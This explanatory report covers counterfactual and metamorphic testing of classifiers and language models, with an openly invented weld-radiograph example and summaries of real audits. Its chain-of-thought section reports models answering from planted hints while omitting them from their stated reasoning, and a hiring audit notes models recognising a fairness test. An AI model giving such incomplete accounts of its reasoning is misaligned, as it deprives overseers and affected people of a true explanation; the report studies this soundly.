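When testers edit text, the usual mistake is to change its meaning by accident. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change the predicted sentiment, as long as the replacement preserves the sentiment. "Inexpensive" is a synonym of "cheap", but using it in "the seats felt cheap" removes most of the complaint.

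### Making pairs from images

The most trustworthy way to change the exposure of a weld film is to X-ray the weld again, because both films are then certain to be physically possible. The typical error is that something else changes between the two shots, such as the film shifting by a few millimetres or the developing chemicals aging. Re-imaging is also slow, and the tester needs access to the welds as well as the old films. It also doesn't work for every factor, since nobody can lengthen a crack in a real weld without changing anything else.

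A simulator calculates the film from a digital model of the weld, so the tester can make a crack exactly one millimetre longer and keep everything else identical. However, the simulator may leave out some of the physics. For example, X-rays scatter inside thick metal and fog the film, so a simulator without scattering may produce unrealistically clear images. *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation* (2023) investigates this for networks that detect defects. ENIQ allows developers to add simulated data to their training sets but wants them to show that the data are representative. The same demand makes sense for test pairs.

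A change of imaging equipment usually affects more than brightness, so darkening an existing film with image software may reproduce only part of the effect. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared simple changes to brightness and contrast with images from a generative model, which learns to produce realistic pictures from examples. On medical scans, the generated images better predicted how much classifiers' performance changed on real data from other sources, and which classifiers handled that data best. The paper claims this only for the specific kinds of change that the generative model represents, so the results don't extend to a scanner unlike any in the model's training examples.

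Generative editors need only an image and a written instruction, such as "remove the serial number". Recent ones follow instructions well but still alter things they should leave alone. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that adding glasses subtly alters the person's hair and skin, changing a car's colour redraws the background, and removing a sign shifts the lighting of the whole scene. In *Rethinking Where to Edit*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show an editor making a person more attractive in one picture and moving an elephant in another, although neither change was part of the instructions.

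One cause is that these editors often start from random noise and generate the whole image again. *SR-Edit* (2026) explains that this can change regions unrelated to the edit, and that a mask separating the region to edit from the rest helps preserve the original. On a weld film, an editor removing the serial number might also smooth away a faint crack at the other end. The classifier would correctly pass the edited film, but the tester would attribute the changed decision to the serial number.

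*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a method that fills a box on a mammogram with healthy-looking tissue. Experts rated the results on a five-point scale, first for whether the whole image looked real and then for whether the tissue in the box looked healthy. They often gave the edited images only 2 or 3 for realism, but often gave real mammograms the same scores. Without the real images for comparison, the researchers could easily have blamed the editing for flaws that were already in the originals.

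Some researchers would rather avoid generative models. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that these models explain one black box with another, which makes it difficult to separate the classifier's behaviour from the generator's biases. Their own method builds changed images from evidence extracted from the classifier. However, it searches for counterfactual explanations, so it is less suited to testing a factor chosen in advance.

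Editing by hand isn't necessarily more precise. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to explain a model's mistakes on handwritten digits and doodles by altering the images. People made larger, meaningful changes rather than the smallest possible ones, bringing the image closer to a typical example of the other class. A radiographer asked to draw a slightly longer crack might similarly draw a more typical one, with sharper edges and more contrast.

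### Making pairs from driving scenes

Testers of self-driving cars mostly change the scene in a simulator or with a generative model. DeepRoad, a testing framework from 2018, used generative networks to alter driving scenes and checked that the inputs were valid. A tester might add rain to a scene and require the steering angle to stay within two degrees of the original, or add a pedestrian and require the car to brake at least as hard as before.

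The typical mistake here is to expect the same behaviour when the correct behaviour has changed. A careful driver slows down in rain, so a relation that required the same speed would penalise a good system. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes reusable patterns for relations, including symmetry. Under a symmetry relation, a car should steer by the same amount in the opposite direction when the tester mirrors the scene. But mirroring also puts traffic on the wrong side of the road and reverses the writing on signs.

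Each driving decision also changes what the car's camera records next. If the car steers slightly differently in the rain, it will be in a different place a second later, and the two runs will then differ in much more than the weather. Testers can avoid this by comparing single decisions on matched images, or they can let both runs continue and compare an overall outcome, such as the smallest distance to another car.

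### Checking the pairs and running the model

Before running the classifier, the tester checks that the edit made the intended change and no others. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* distinguishes unimplemented changes from unintended ones, and either can spoil a test. If half of the serial number is still legible after the edit, an unchanged decision is little evidence that the classifier ignores the number.

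*GEditBench v2* (2026) uses a model to look for unintended changes. The model is told to identify the area the edit was meant to affect, ignore it, and judge how well the rest of the image was preserved. This could help a tester sort through thousands of pairs, but a classifier may react to differences too faint for the model to notice. For the serial number, subtracting one image from the other works better. Every pixel outside the corner should give zero, and if some don't, the tester can copy the original pixels back. Subtraction doesn't work for exposure, which changes every pixel, so the tester compares the position of the weld and the measured outline of the defect instead. These checks don't require the classifier's decisions, and the person doing them should ideally not have seen them, since people are tempted to find fault with pairs that gave an unwelcome result.

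The tester must then run the same version of the classifier that will enter service. ENIQ's guidance for machine learning assumes that developers freeze the trained model and give it a version number, so that the model in the plant is the one that was qualified. The test should also include any software that prepares films for the classifier. If that software adjusts brightness automatically, it might cancel out much of the change in exposure, and a test without it would make the system look worse than it is.

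### Four hundred films at two exposures

Suppose the tester follows the card for 400 welds with defects confirmed by laboratory examination. The classifier flags 376 films at normal exposure and 372 at the reduced exposure, so detection falls from 94% to 93%. A report that gave only these totals would suggest that exposure hardly matters.

Matching the two films of each weld gives a different impression:

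| | Flagged at reduced exposure | Cleared at reduced exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at normal exposure | 358 | 18 | 376 |
| Cleared at normal exposure | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 372 | 28 | 400 |

The decision changed for 18 + 14 = 32 welds, a flip rate of 8%. The 95% interval, about 5.7% to 11.1%, is entirely above the 3% allowance, so the claim fails by the rule on the card. The totals didn't show this because the changes in one direction almost cancelled out those in the other.

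McNemar's test uses only the 32 changed decisions to check for a net shift in detection. If the lower exposure made the classifier no more likely to lose a defect than to gain one, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 14 would occur about 60% of the time (p ≈ 0.6). The result is no evidence of a net shift, but it doesn't prove there is none. The 95% interval for the change in detection runs from a fall of about 3.8 percentage points to a rise of about 1.8.

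A much worse result could have produced the same flip rate. If 28 films had gone from flagged to cleared and only 4 from cleared to flagged, the flip rate would still be 8%, but detection would have fallen from 94% to 88% and the p-value would be about 0.00002. A tester therefore needs to report the number of flips in each direction as well as the total.

The kind of defect matters too. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) tested a network on 246 weld radiographs and estimated the cost of its mistakes. The network classified nine films with defects as having no anomaly, seven of which showed porosity. Their cost model uses lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't reach the full depth of the joint, as the baseline. A failure caused by an unrepaired crack costs half as much as one caused by lack of penetration, and a failure caused by porosity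 costs a tenth as much as that baseline. If all 18 lost detections were cracks and all 14 gained were pores, the lost ones would have a total weight of 9 and the gained ones 1.4. The reduced exposure would then have made the system considerably less safe, even though the numbers of lost and gained detections are similar.

All 400 welds were defective, so the test could not measure false alarms. ENIQ advises watching these closely. Most welds are sound, so a classifier has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a defect, and a rise in false alarms may be the earliest sign that it is receiving unfamiliar data. The tester could check for false alarms by repeating the exposure test on sound welds.

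### Tracing the failures

The classifier flagged 376 films at normal exposure and cleared 18 of them, or about 5%, when the exposure changed. It cleared the other 24 at normal exposure but flagged 14 of them, or 58%, when the exposure changed. This suggests that most of the defects it missed were borderline cases. The recorded scores would confirm this if they were mostly close to 0.5 for the films whose classification changed. Lowering the threshold might then catch many of the missed defects, but it would also cause more false alarms.

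The tester next looks for what the 32 welds have in common. Low contrast is a likely cause. *WRT-SAM* (2025), which describes a network that outlines defects on weld radiographs, says the network's handling of low-contrast defects still needs improvement. If most of the 32 defects are faint, the classifier may be close to the limit of what the films show. But if many are large and dark, the training data is more likely to be the cause. For example, most of the defective films in training may have come from a plant that used long exposures, which taught the classifier to associate dark films with defects.

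A counterfactual explanation can help show what a classifier relies on. Di Francesco and colleagues took a film that their network had correctly classified as showing lack of penetration, and searched for changes that would make the network classify it as having no anomaly. Some of the changes fell on the dark region where weld metal was missing, which suggests that the network was using the defect itself. If the same search on the 18 lost films mostly changed the background, the tester would suspect that the classifier had learned a shortcut. Such searches can also find meaningless changes, so the tester could check this suspicion by making new pairs in which only the background differs.

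### What happens to the safety case

The company has to record that the exposure claim failed and then find every part of the safety case that relied on it. Some parts will still hold if the company replaces the failed claim with a weaker one, that detection meets the target of 90% at 95% confidence at each of the two exposures. The classifier flagged enough defective films to support that claim. Other parts will fail. For example, if the plant's procedure tells staff to retake any doubtful film and accept the classifier's second decision, it relies on two films of the same weld normally getting the same answer. For 18 of these welds, a retake at lower exposure would have cleared a defect that the classifier had already found.

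Alternatively, the company could narrow the operating conditions by limiting the reduction in exposure to 10%. Under ENIQ's methodology, a qualification is valid only within the boundaries set for its essential parameters, and the inspection procedure has to keep the equipment within them. The company would have to test the new limit, because a neural network's behaviour at 10% can't be inferred from its behaviour at 20%. If the decision changed for 5 of the 400 welds at the new limit, the interval would run from about 0.5% to 2.9%, and the narrower claim would pass. The plant would also need a way to reject films outside the limit.

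The company could use the instability by taking two films of every weld, one at each exposure, and flagging the weld if the classifier flags either film. In this test, that would have caught 390 of the 400 defects (97.5%), but it would double the number of X-rays and probably produce more false alarms.

Retraining the classifier on films with a wider range of exposures may remove the problem at its source, but it takes the most work. The tester has to repeat the detection test and every counterfactual test, since retraining can change any of the results. Di Francesco and colleagues recommend reviewing the safety case whenever a model is retrained. The York guidance requires test data to be separate from the data used for learning, so if the developers train on films of the 32 welds that exposed the problem, they can't use those films to show that they have fixed it, and the company will have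 to find more defective welds.

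## What counterfactual tests have revealed

The exposure test on weld films is an invented example, but researchers have run tests like it on real systems. Some of the most detailed involve skin cancer apps and language models that give medical advice or screen job applicants. Several tests revealed faults that an accuracy score would have hidden. In some of the more careful recent tests, researchers looked for bias and found almost none.

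### Five skin cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers designed to tell melanoma from harmless skin marks that look like it. Two came from publicly available smartphone apps, and the researchers extracted the networks from the apps' installation files. The third, ModelDerm, was an academic model, and a later version is approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known classifier that its developers had described as performing at a dermatologist's level, and SIIM-ISIC imitated the winner of a 2020 competition.

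For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to alter photographs of skin until the classifier changed its answer. The generator had to keep each picture realistic and close to the original, and change only what affected the classifier's output. It made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, instead of with the original, guards against flaws that the generator adds to every picture, because both would have them. The team had to train ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image collection, and each took between a week and a month on a single graphics card.

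Two dermatologists then compared the two versions of each of 192 photographs, 92 taken with ordinary cameras and 100 with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The dermatologists saw the pairs in random order and didn't know which version the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they saw.

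The dermatologists most often noted a darker lesion, a difference that appeared in most pairs. This is reassuring because dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign. More worryingly, some classifiers responded to hair, to the grooves in the surrounding skin, or to how pink that skin was. For SIIM-ISIC, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in 42% of the dermatoscope pairs. Scanoma, one of the two apps, called a harmless lesion malignant partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

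The generated images are counterfactual explanations, because the generator searched for changes that would alter a classifier's answer. To check one of the findings, DeGrave and colleagues ran something closer to a counterfactual test. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed calculation, left everything else alone, and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, consistent with the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lighting and camera settings can tint a photograph in much the same way, so they might change a classifier's answer for a borderline mole.

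The colour test is the most convincing part of the study because it depends on neither the generator nor the dermatologists' observations. Colour was the only feature the researchers could change this cleanly, so the findings about hair and skin grooves still depend on the generated images and on what the two dermatologists noticed and could describe.

In the audit, the malignant versions tended to have darker skin around the lesion, especially for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator couldn't separate darker skin from dimmer light, so it was unclear which the classifier was responding to. A classifier that treats dark skin as a sign of cancer will raise more false alarms for patients with dark skin. One that is sensitive to lighting may do the same indirectly, because camera makers tend to tune their colours for light skin.

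Accuracy testing did give some warning, since none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on images from Stanford's clinics that their developers couldn't have used in training. But a developer can't tell from a low score whether to collect more pictures of dark skin, correct the colour balance or start again.

The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, came out in December 2023. Some later work has concentrated on making better images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a generator that adds signs of disease to retinal images of healthy eyes while keeping the blood vessels and optic disc recognisable, and experts considered the results realistic. Better images make an audit easier, but someone still has to examine them and work out what changed. Kelly and colleagues, whose method avoids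 generative models, leave to future work the question of whether clinicians find their images useful for auditing.

### Medical advice that depends on how the patient writes

A patient who types in capitals or leaves extra spaces has the same illness as one who writes neatly. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested whether language models treat them alike in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). They took 61 questions from cancer patients, which GPT-4 had helped to write, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on the patient's sex. They then edited every message in nine ways:

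- two edits swapped or removed the patient's gender
- two made the tone uncertain or dramatic
- five added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the whole message in lower or upper case.

Four models, including GPT-4 and a specialist medical model, answered the original and edited messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer included advice to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

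Language models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers ran the original messages several times and measured how much more often the advice changed after an edit than between repeats. On average, advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often after an edit. All nine edits had a statistically significant effect, and the dramatic tone had the largest, at about 13 points.

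Many of these changes would have left patients with less care. Judged against clinicians' answers, the edits raised the rate at which models wrongly recommended self-care by about 4 percentage points on average, but overall accuracy on these messages did not change. As in the exposure test, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, even if more people who need a doctor are told to look after themselves.

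The result for dramatic language is weaker than it looks because the rewriting may have changed what the patients reported. One of the tested models, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages, and its dramatic versions of the cancer questions were about 15% longer than the originals. If "my chest hurts" becomes "my chest is absolutely killing me", the patient has arguably reported a worse symptom, and the advice should perhaps change. The extra spaces are better evidence because a script added them, so they can't have changed the meaning. They still changed the advice about managing at home 6.4 percentage points more often than repetition did.

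Llama-3-8B also sorted all the models' answers into categories. Gourabathina and colleagues checked samples of its work by hand, but they still list its use as a limitation. Another limitation is that they had clinicians' answers for only 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit ones. They argue that the advice changes when it shouldn't, not that a particular edit will reliably push it in a particular direction.

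After the script added spaces to the messages, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. This gap widened only when the formatting changed, so a test that only swapped "he" and "she" in tidy messages would have missed it.

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly drawn from medical licensing questions, using either a written summary or a simulated conversation with a patient. This time accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on the edit and the format. An ordinary accuracy test would have detected this drop only if it included badly formatted messages. All four models are now several generations old, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to current systems.

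### The same patient with a different identity

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a much larger study, which Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social identity but not the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for patients labelled as having high incomes.

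An accuracy test could miss this, since each recommendation might look defensible for the patient who received it. The fault is visible only when two versions of the same case are compared. How serious it is depends on the metamorphic relation. There is no good medical reason to scan rich patients more often, so a difference there is plainly a failure. But a doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer, because someone with nowhere to rest may recover badly. According to the summary, the differences that Omar and colleagues found had no support from clinical reasoning or established guidelines. Still, a tester who expects identical treatment for every identity has to argue, for each identity, that a difference would be unjustified.

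Doctors in the US treat the pain of Black and Hispanic patients less than that of white patients, a well-documented bias. A more recent audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), tested whether language models do the same. It ran 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases of acute pain and on 50 cases that clinicians had written for an earlier study. Each case appeared with eight identities, combining four races with two sexes. Some versions stated the identity, and others only gave the patient a name that suggested it.

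In the larger of the audit's two experiments, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about one comparison in 20, or nearly 70 in total, would look significant by chance. The data were also precise enough to rule out any difference of more than one point in pain ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. For 237 of the 238 comparisons on the clinicians' cases, they ruled out any difference of more than a quarter of a point.

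The result for opioids is less conclusive. In the smaller experiment, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong drug. A difference that large would be a very serious bias. They report that they detected no difference, but don't claim this proves there is none. They also wrote the six acute cases with help from a language model, and no clinician reviewed them.

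Responses varied far more between models than between patients. One configuration gave the white male reference patient the high opioid dose in 6% of responses, while another did so in 93%. Differences in software and prompt format may explain part of this gap. A hospital that ran only the counterfactual test could approve both configurations as fair, even though at least one must be treating pain badly. To find out which, the hospital would have to compare the responses with good clinical practice.

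Earlier audits found much more bias than Young and Matthews did. They think this may be partly because few researchers measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who reran unchanged prompts through a clinical AI agent. The agent's decision changed in 8.7% of repeats overall, but in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average rate of change ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

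These figures make some older results hard to interpret. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. If the models were as unstable as the worst of those Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, a flip rate of 9.9% could be entirely noise, though 43.8% would be much harder to attribute to noise. The two studies used different tasks, so nobody can simply subtract one set of figures from the other.

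The effect also depends on which kind of identity testers change. Young and Matthews describe another triage audit, which compared models' decisions with patients' outcomes. It found harmful changes in priority when the record mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but none for race, language or insurance. Developers may have trained models to be especially careful about race. A tester who changes only race and sex could miss the harmful changes this audit found.

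### Applicants who differ only in name

Economists have tested employers for discrimination by sending out pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US job advertisements, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

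GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points economists found in a large study of human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies. Every tested model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

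Accuracy testing couldn't have found these gaps, because nobody knows whether an invented candidate deserves an interview.

The number of pairs with different answers varied much more between models than the gap did. Gao and colleagues give the full split for GPT-3.5-turbo. The splits for the other two models in the table can be calculated from their totals and gaps.

| Model | Pairs with different answers | Only the white name got "yes" | Only the Black name got "yes" | Gap |
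|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 (5.8%) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points, favouring white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 (15.2%) | about 1,460 | about 2,180 | 3.01 points, favouring Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 (2.3%) | about 190 | about 350 | 0.67 points, favouring Black names |

Changing the name changed Llama's answer for nearly one pair in six, but most of these changes cancelled each other out. The changes that cancelled out could come from associations with particular names that have nothing to do with race, or from instability in the model. The study had no pairs with two white male names, which would have helped separate these explanations. The evidence for the gaps is stronger, because random changes wouldn't produce a split as uneven as 953 to 443.

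Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias against minorities first overshot and then improved. OpenAI's models fit this pattern: GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap in 2026. But only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, too few to establish what models were generally like then. The study also didn't examine how developers trained the models.

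Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, suspected that results like these depend on how the auditor asks the question. An earlier study of requests for charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 12 basic applications in each field and 40 pairs of names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it against three others.

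The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than white ones (interval 0.002 to 0.092). This difference is about half the effect in the charity study and was not significant after correction, but it points in the same direction as most of the newer models' results in the study by Gao and colleagues. The gap in shortlisting, averaged over the five models, was 0.2 percentage points and could easily be zero. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an average over five models can hide a one-percentage-point gap in one of them.

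To test whether their audit could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran altered the triage rankings to penalise one group by known amounts. The analysis estimated an added difference of 0.5 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.1 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The audit would therefore have detected a moderate bias in the rankings but could have missed a small one. Few audits include a check like this, and without one it is hard to tell whether a finding of no bias means that the model is fair or that the test doesn't work.

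A candidate's position on the list seemed to matter at least as much as the name. Candidates listed first gained about 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference between these effects may have been due to chance. When the four applications differed only in the names, or only in a hobby, the models ranked them all equal and, when asked, usually described the comparison as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of applications of differing quality, where the comparison was less obvious.

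Researchers studying hiring applications nearly reported a bias that wasn't there. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the applications, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white names, but the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01. They note that paired tests are designed to prevent this mistake.

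Other evidence on hiring is similarly mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews several studies in which models scored or ranked some groups of names lower. It also reviews evidence from India, where one study found that models shortlisted more candidates with names from dominant castes and another found no significant effect from changing the names in interview transcripts.

A name is also only one signal of an applicant's background. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), language models could infer ethnic or cultural background from Australian résumés after the researchers had removed identifying details. The researchers note that this doesn't show any effect on hiring decisions. But a tester who changes only the name may leave other clues in place, such as a school or a language, and produce an applicant whose details suggest different backgrounds.

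### Checking a model's stated reasons

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A counterfactual test can help answer Adelard's question of whether this reasoning shows the real rationale for a decision. The tester adds a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes to B and the reasoning doesn't mention the cue, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

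Suppose a tester asks a model 200 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a cue pointing to a wrong option. The model switches to that option on 56 questions. When the tester repeats the questions without the cue, it switches to that option on 6, so the cue probably accounts for about 50 of the changes. The model's reasoning mentions the cue in 14 of the 56 cases and omits it in the other 42. Even if all 6 chance changes are among those 42, about 36 answers depended on a cue that the reasoning left out. On an ordinary accuracy test without cues, this model could score very well and its reasoning could look faultless.

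Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models tended to choose "A" for the real question and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic applied a similar test to newer models trained to reason at length before answering. These models also often used hints in the prompt without mentioning them.

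Planted hints are artificial, and *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a test that is closer to real use. The researchers change facts already in the question, such as a person's sex or a patient's symptoms, and estimate how much each one affects the answer. They then compare that effect with how important the model's explanation makes the fact seem. If changing an applicant's sex often changes the decision but the explanations discuss only experience, they are misleading. The same method could be applied to the hiring and medical audits, which recorded changes in decisions but mostly did not record how the model would have explained them.

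Some results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. The comparison used a single exam and only one kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how the tester delivers the cue, so a different set of cues could change how often a model mentions them.

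Researchers have also tried to make models mention cues more often. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) tested steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's internal values as it generates text. They used three small models that anyone can download, including one from the Qwen 3.5 family. Steering reduced the number of answers that depended on a cue the reasoning didn't mention, but the models followed the cues about as often as before. In the example with 200 questions, this would be like raising the mentions from 14 to 40 while the number of moved answers stayed at 56. The model would be no more accurate, but a reader could see why many of its answers are suspect.

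Another option is to train models to mention the cues that influence their answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reproduces instructions from earlier work for rewriting a model's reasoning so that it mentions the cue. The mention must be short and natural, and must not use the word "bias". A model trained on such examples might learn to mention anything that looks like a hint, whether or not the hint affected its answer. Testing it on new kinds of cue helps, and the paper holds some out for this, including a claim that several other language models agreed on an answer. A tester would also need cues that the model doesn't follow, to check that its reasoning doesn't cite those as influences too.

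*Is chain-of-thought really not explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. A model might work through a problem in the steps it writes down and use the hint only to choose between two options at the end. Its written reasoning would then be incomplete, but the model would still have used those steps. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written steps by altering them. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

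A model's stated reasoning can mislead by leaving out a factor that affected the decision, even if the model actually used every step it lists. A recruiter who reads that an applicant lacked experience also needs to know whether the applicant's name affected the decision.

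## When a counterfactual result misleads

A counterfactual explanation can also leave out the most important factor, even if everything in it is true. Usually, many changes would have altered the decision, and whoever reports the explanation chooses one of them. A tester who chooses the change before seeing any results avoids this problem, but others remain. For example, an image editor may alter more than the tester intended, which can make the result misleading whether the change was found by a search or listed in advance.

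### Choosing which explanation to report

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares the widely varying explanations that ten algorithms produced for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset. Although a developer debugging her own model can learn from all ten, a lender with something to hide can pick the one that looks best. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warned in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that this choice gives decision makers unchecked power.

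Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, turn this worry into a definition. An explanation's specification is the complete procedure behind it: the models, the search methods, and a utility function that scores each candidate, with a rule for breaking ties. The utility function ranks every candidate that the procedure could produce for a given input. An explanation e is cherry-picked if

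rank(e) > 1

which means that a better explanation existed by the provider's own criterion, and the provider reported a different one.

In one example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. The lender's criterion is to choose the counterfactual that changes the fewest features. She would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man, which changes two features and is the best option by that criterion. She would also have got it if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent contract and been a year older, which changes three. A lender who reports the second counterfactual to hide the role of gender is cherry-picking.

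The lender can also cover this up by looking at the candidates first and then claiming to prefer the smallest overall distance, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. The explanation that mentions gender then has a distance of 1.044 and the other has 1.025, so the lender appears to have followed its criterion. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. Developers of the weld classifier could similarly hide the role of contrast in the two-feature film by reporting the length explanation and naming the unscaled distance as their criterion.

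How much an auditor can detect depends on her access. With full access, she has the code, the models, the stated criterion and the random seeds, which determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues tested this level of access with a model that predicts income from census data. In their scenario, the provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactuals, the auditor reran the search and found closer ones. When the provider claimed to change the fewest features, the auditor found no discrepancies for the first ten people, because many explanations tied for the fewest changes. She found discrepancies for eight of the first 100. An auditor who chose ten of those 100 at random would have had about a 42% chance of finding none.

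With partial access, an auditor may know the method but not the seeds, and must judge whether the reported explanations look unusual. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, averaging each run over 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other only non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the unrestricted ones. This can happen because the search program stops at the first change that works, and limiting the features can keep it from making unnecessary changes.

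If she has only the explanations, detection is practically impossible. Hinns and colleagues prove that it is strictly impossible when there are no limits on the model, the method or the criterion. She may still succeed if the provider claims to use a simple model. Suppose a lender says that its model is a weighted sum of income and gender, but its explanations imply that it accepts one gender only at incomes above €50,000 and the other only at incomes below that. No weighted sum can do this, so the lender's account must be false.

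Even when a provider discloses its search, rerunning it can confirm only that it produces the reported explanation. The provider may have tried 50 other searches first. Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand by setting seeds by policy, stating the search budget as a number of evaluations, and using standard criteria for each industry.

An inspector of the weld classifier doesn't need to prove that anyone cherry-picked. If she can run the classifier, she can search with several distance measures and find the contrast explanation herself. Wachter and colleagues also thought that several diverse explanations might often help people more than the closest one.

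Companies can be selective about counterfactual tests too. A company might run 30 tests, fail four and report only the 26 it passed. This is easier to prevent, because the tester can give the inspector the full list before running any tests and then account for every entry. A company that writes its own list can still leave out tests it expects to fail, which is a good reason to have someone independent write it.

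### Edits that change too much

The nearest input that changes a decision may combine features in a way no real applicant does. Verma and colleagues describe penalties for unrealistic combinations. These penalties lead the search to an input slightly further from the original, so the suggested change is larger but more believable.

A search can also change several features at once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes this problem in classifiers that rely on a shortcut correlated with other features. A method that takes the most direct path to the decision boundary can change a person's hair colour, gender and makeup in a single edit, so someone comparing the two pictures can't tell which change affected the classification. The paper's method changes one concept at a time and limits how far each edit can go, because small fixed steps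 barely alter the picture and large ones make it unrealistic.

A tester who chooses the change in advance avoids this problem but still relies on the editor not to alter the rest of the film. Stating the metamorphic relation beforehand doesn't remove that reliance, because the relation assumes that only the serial number changed.

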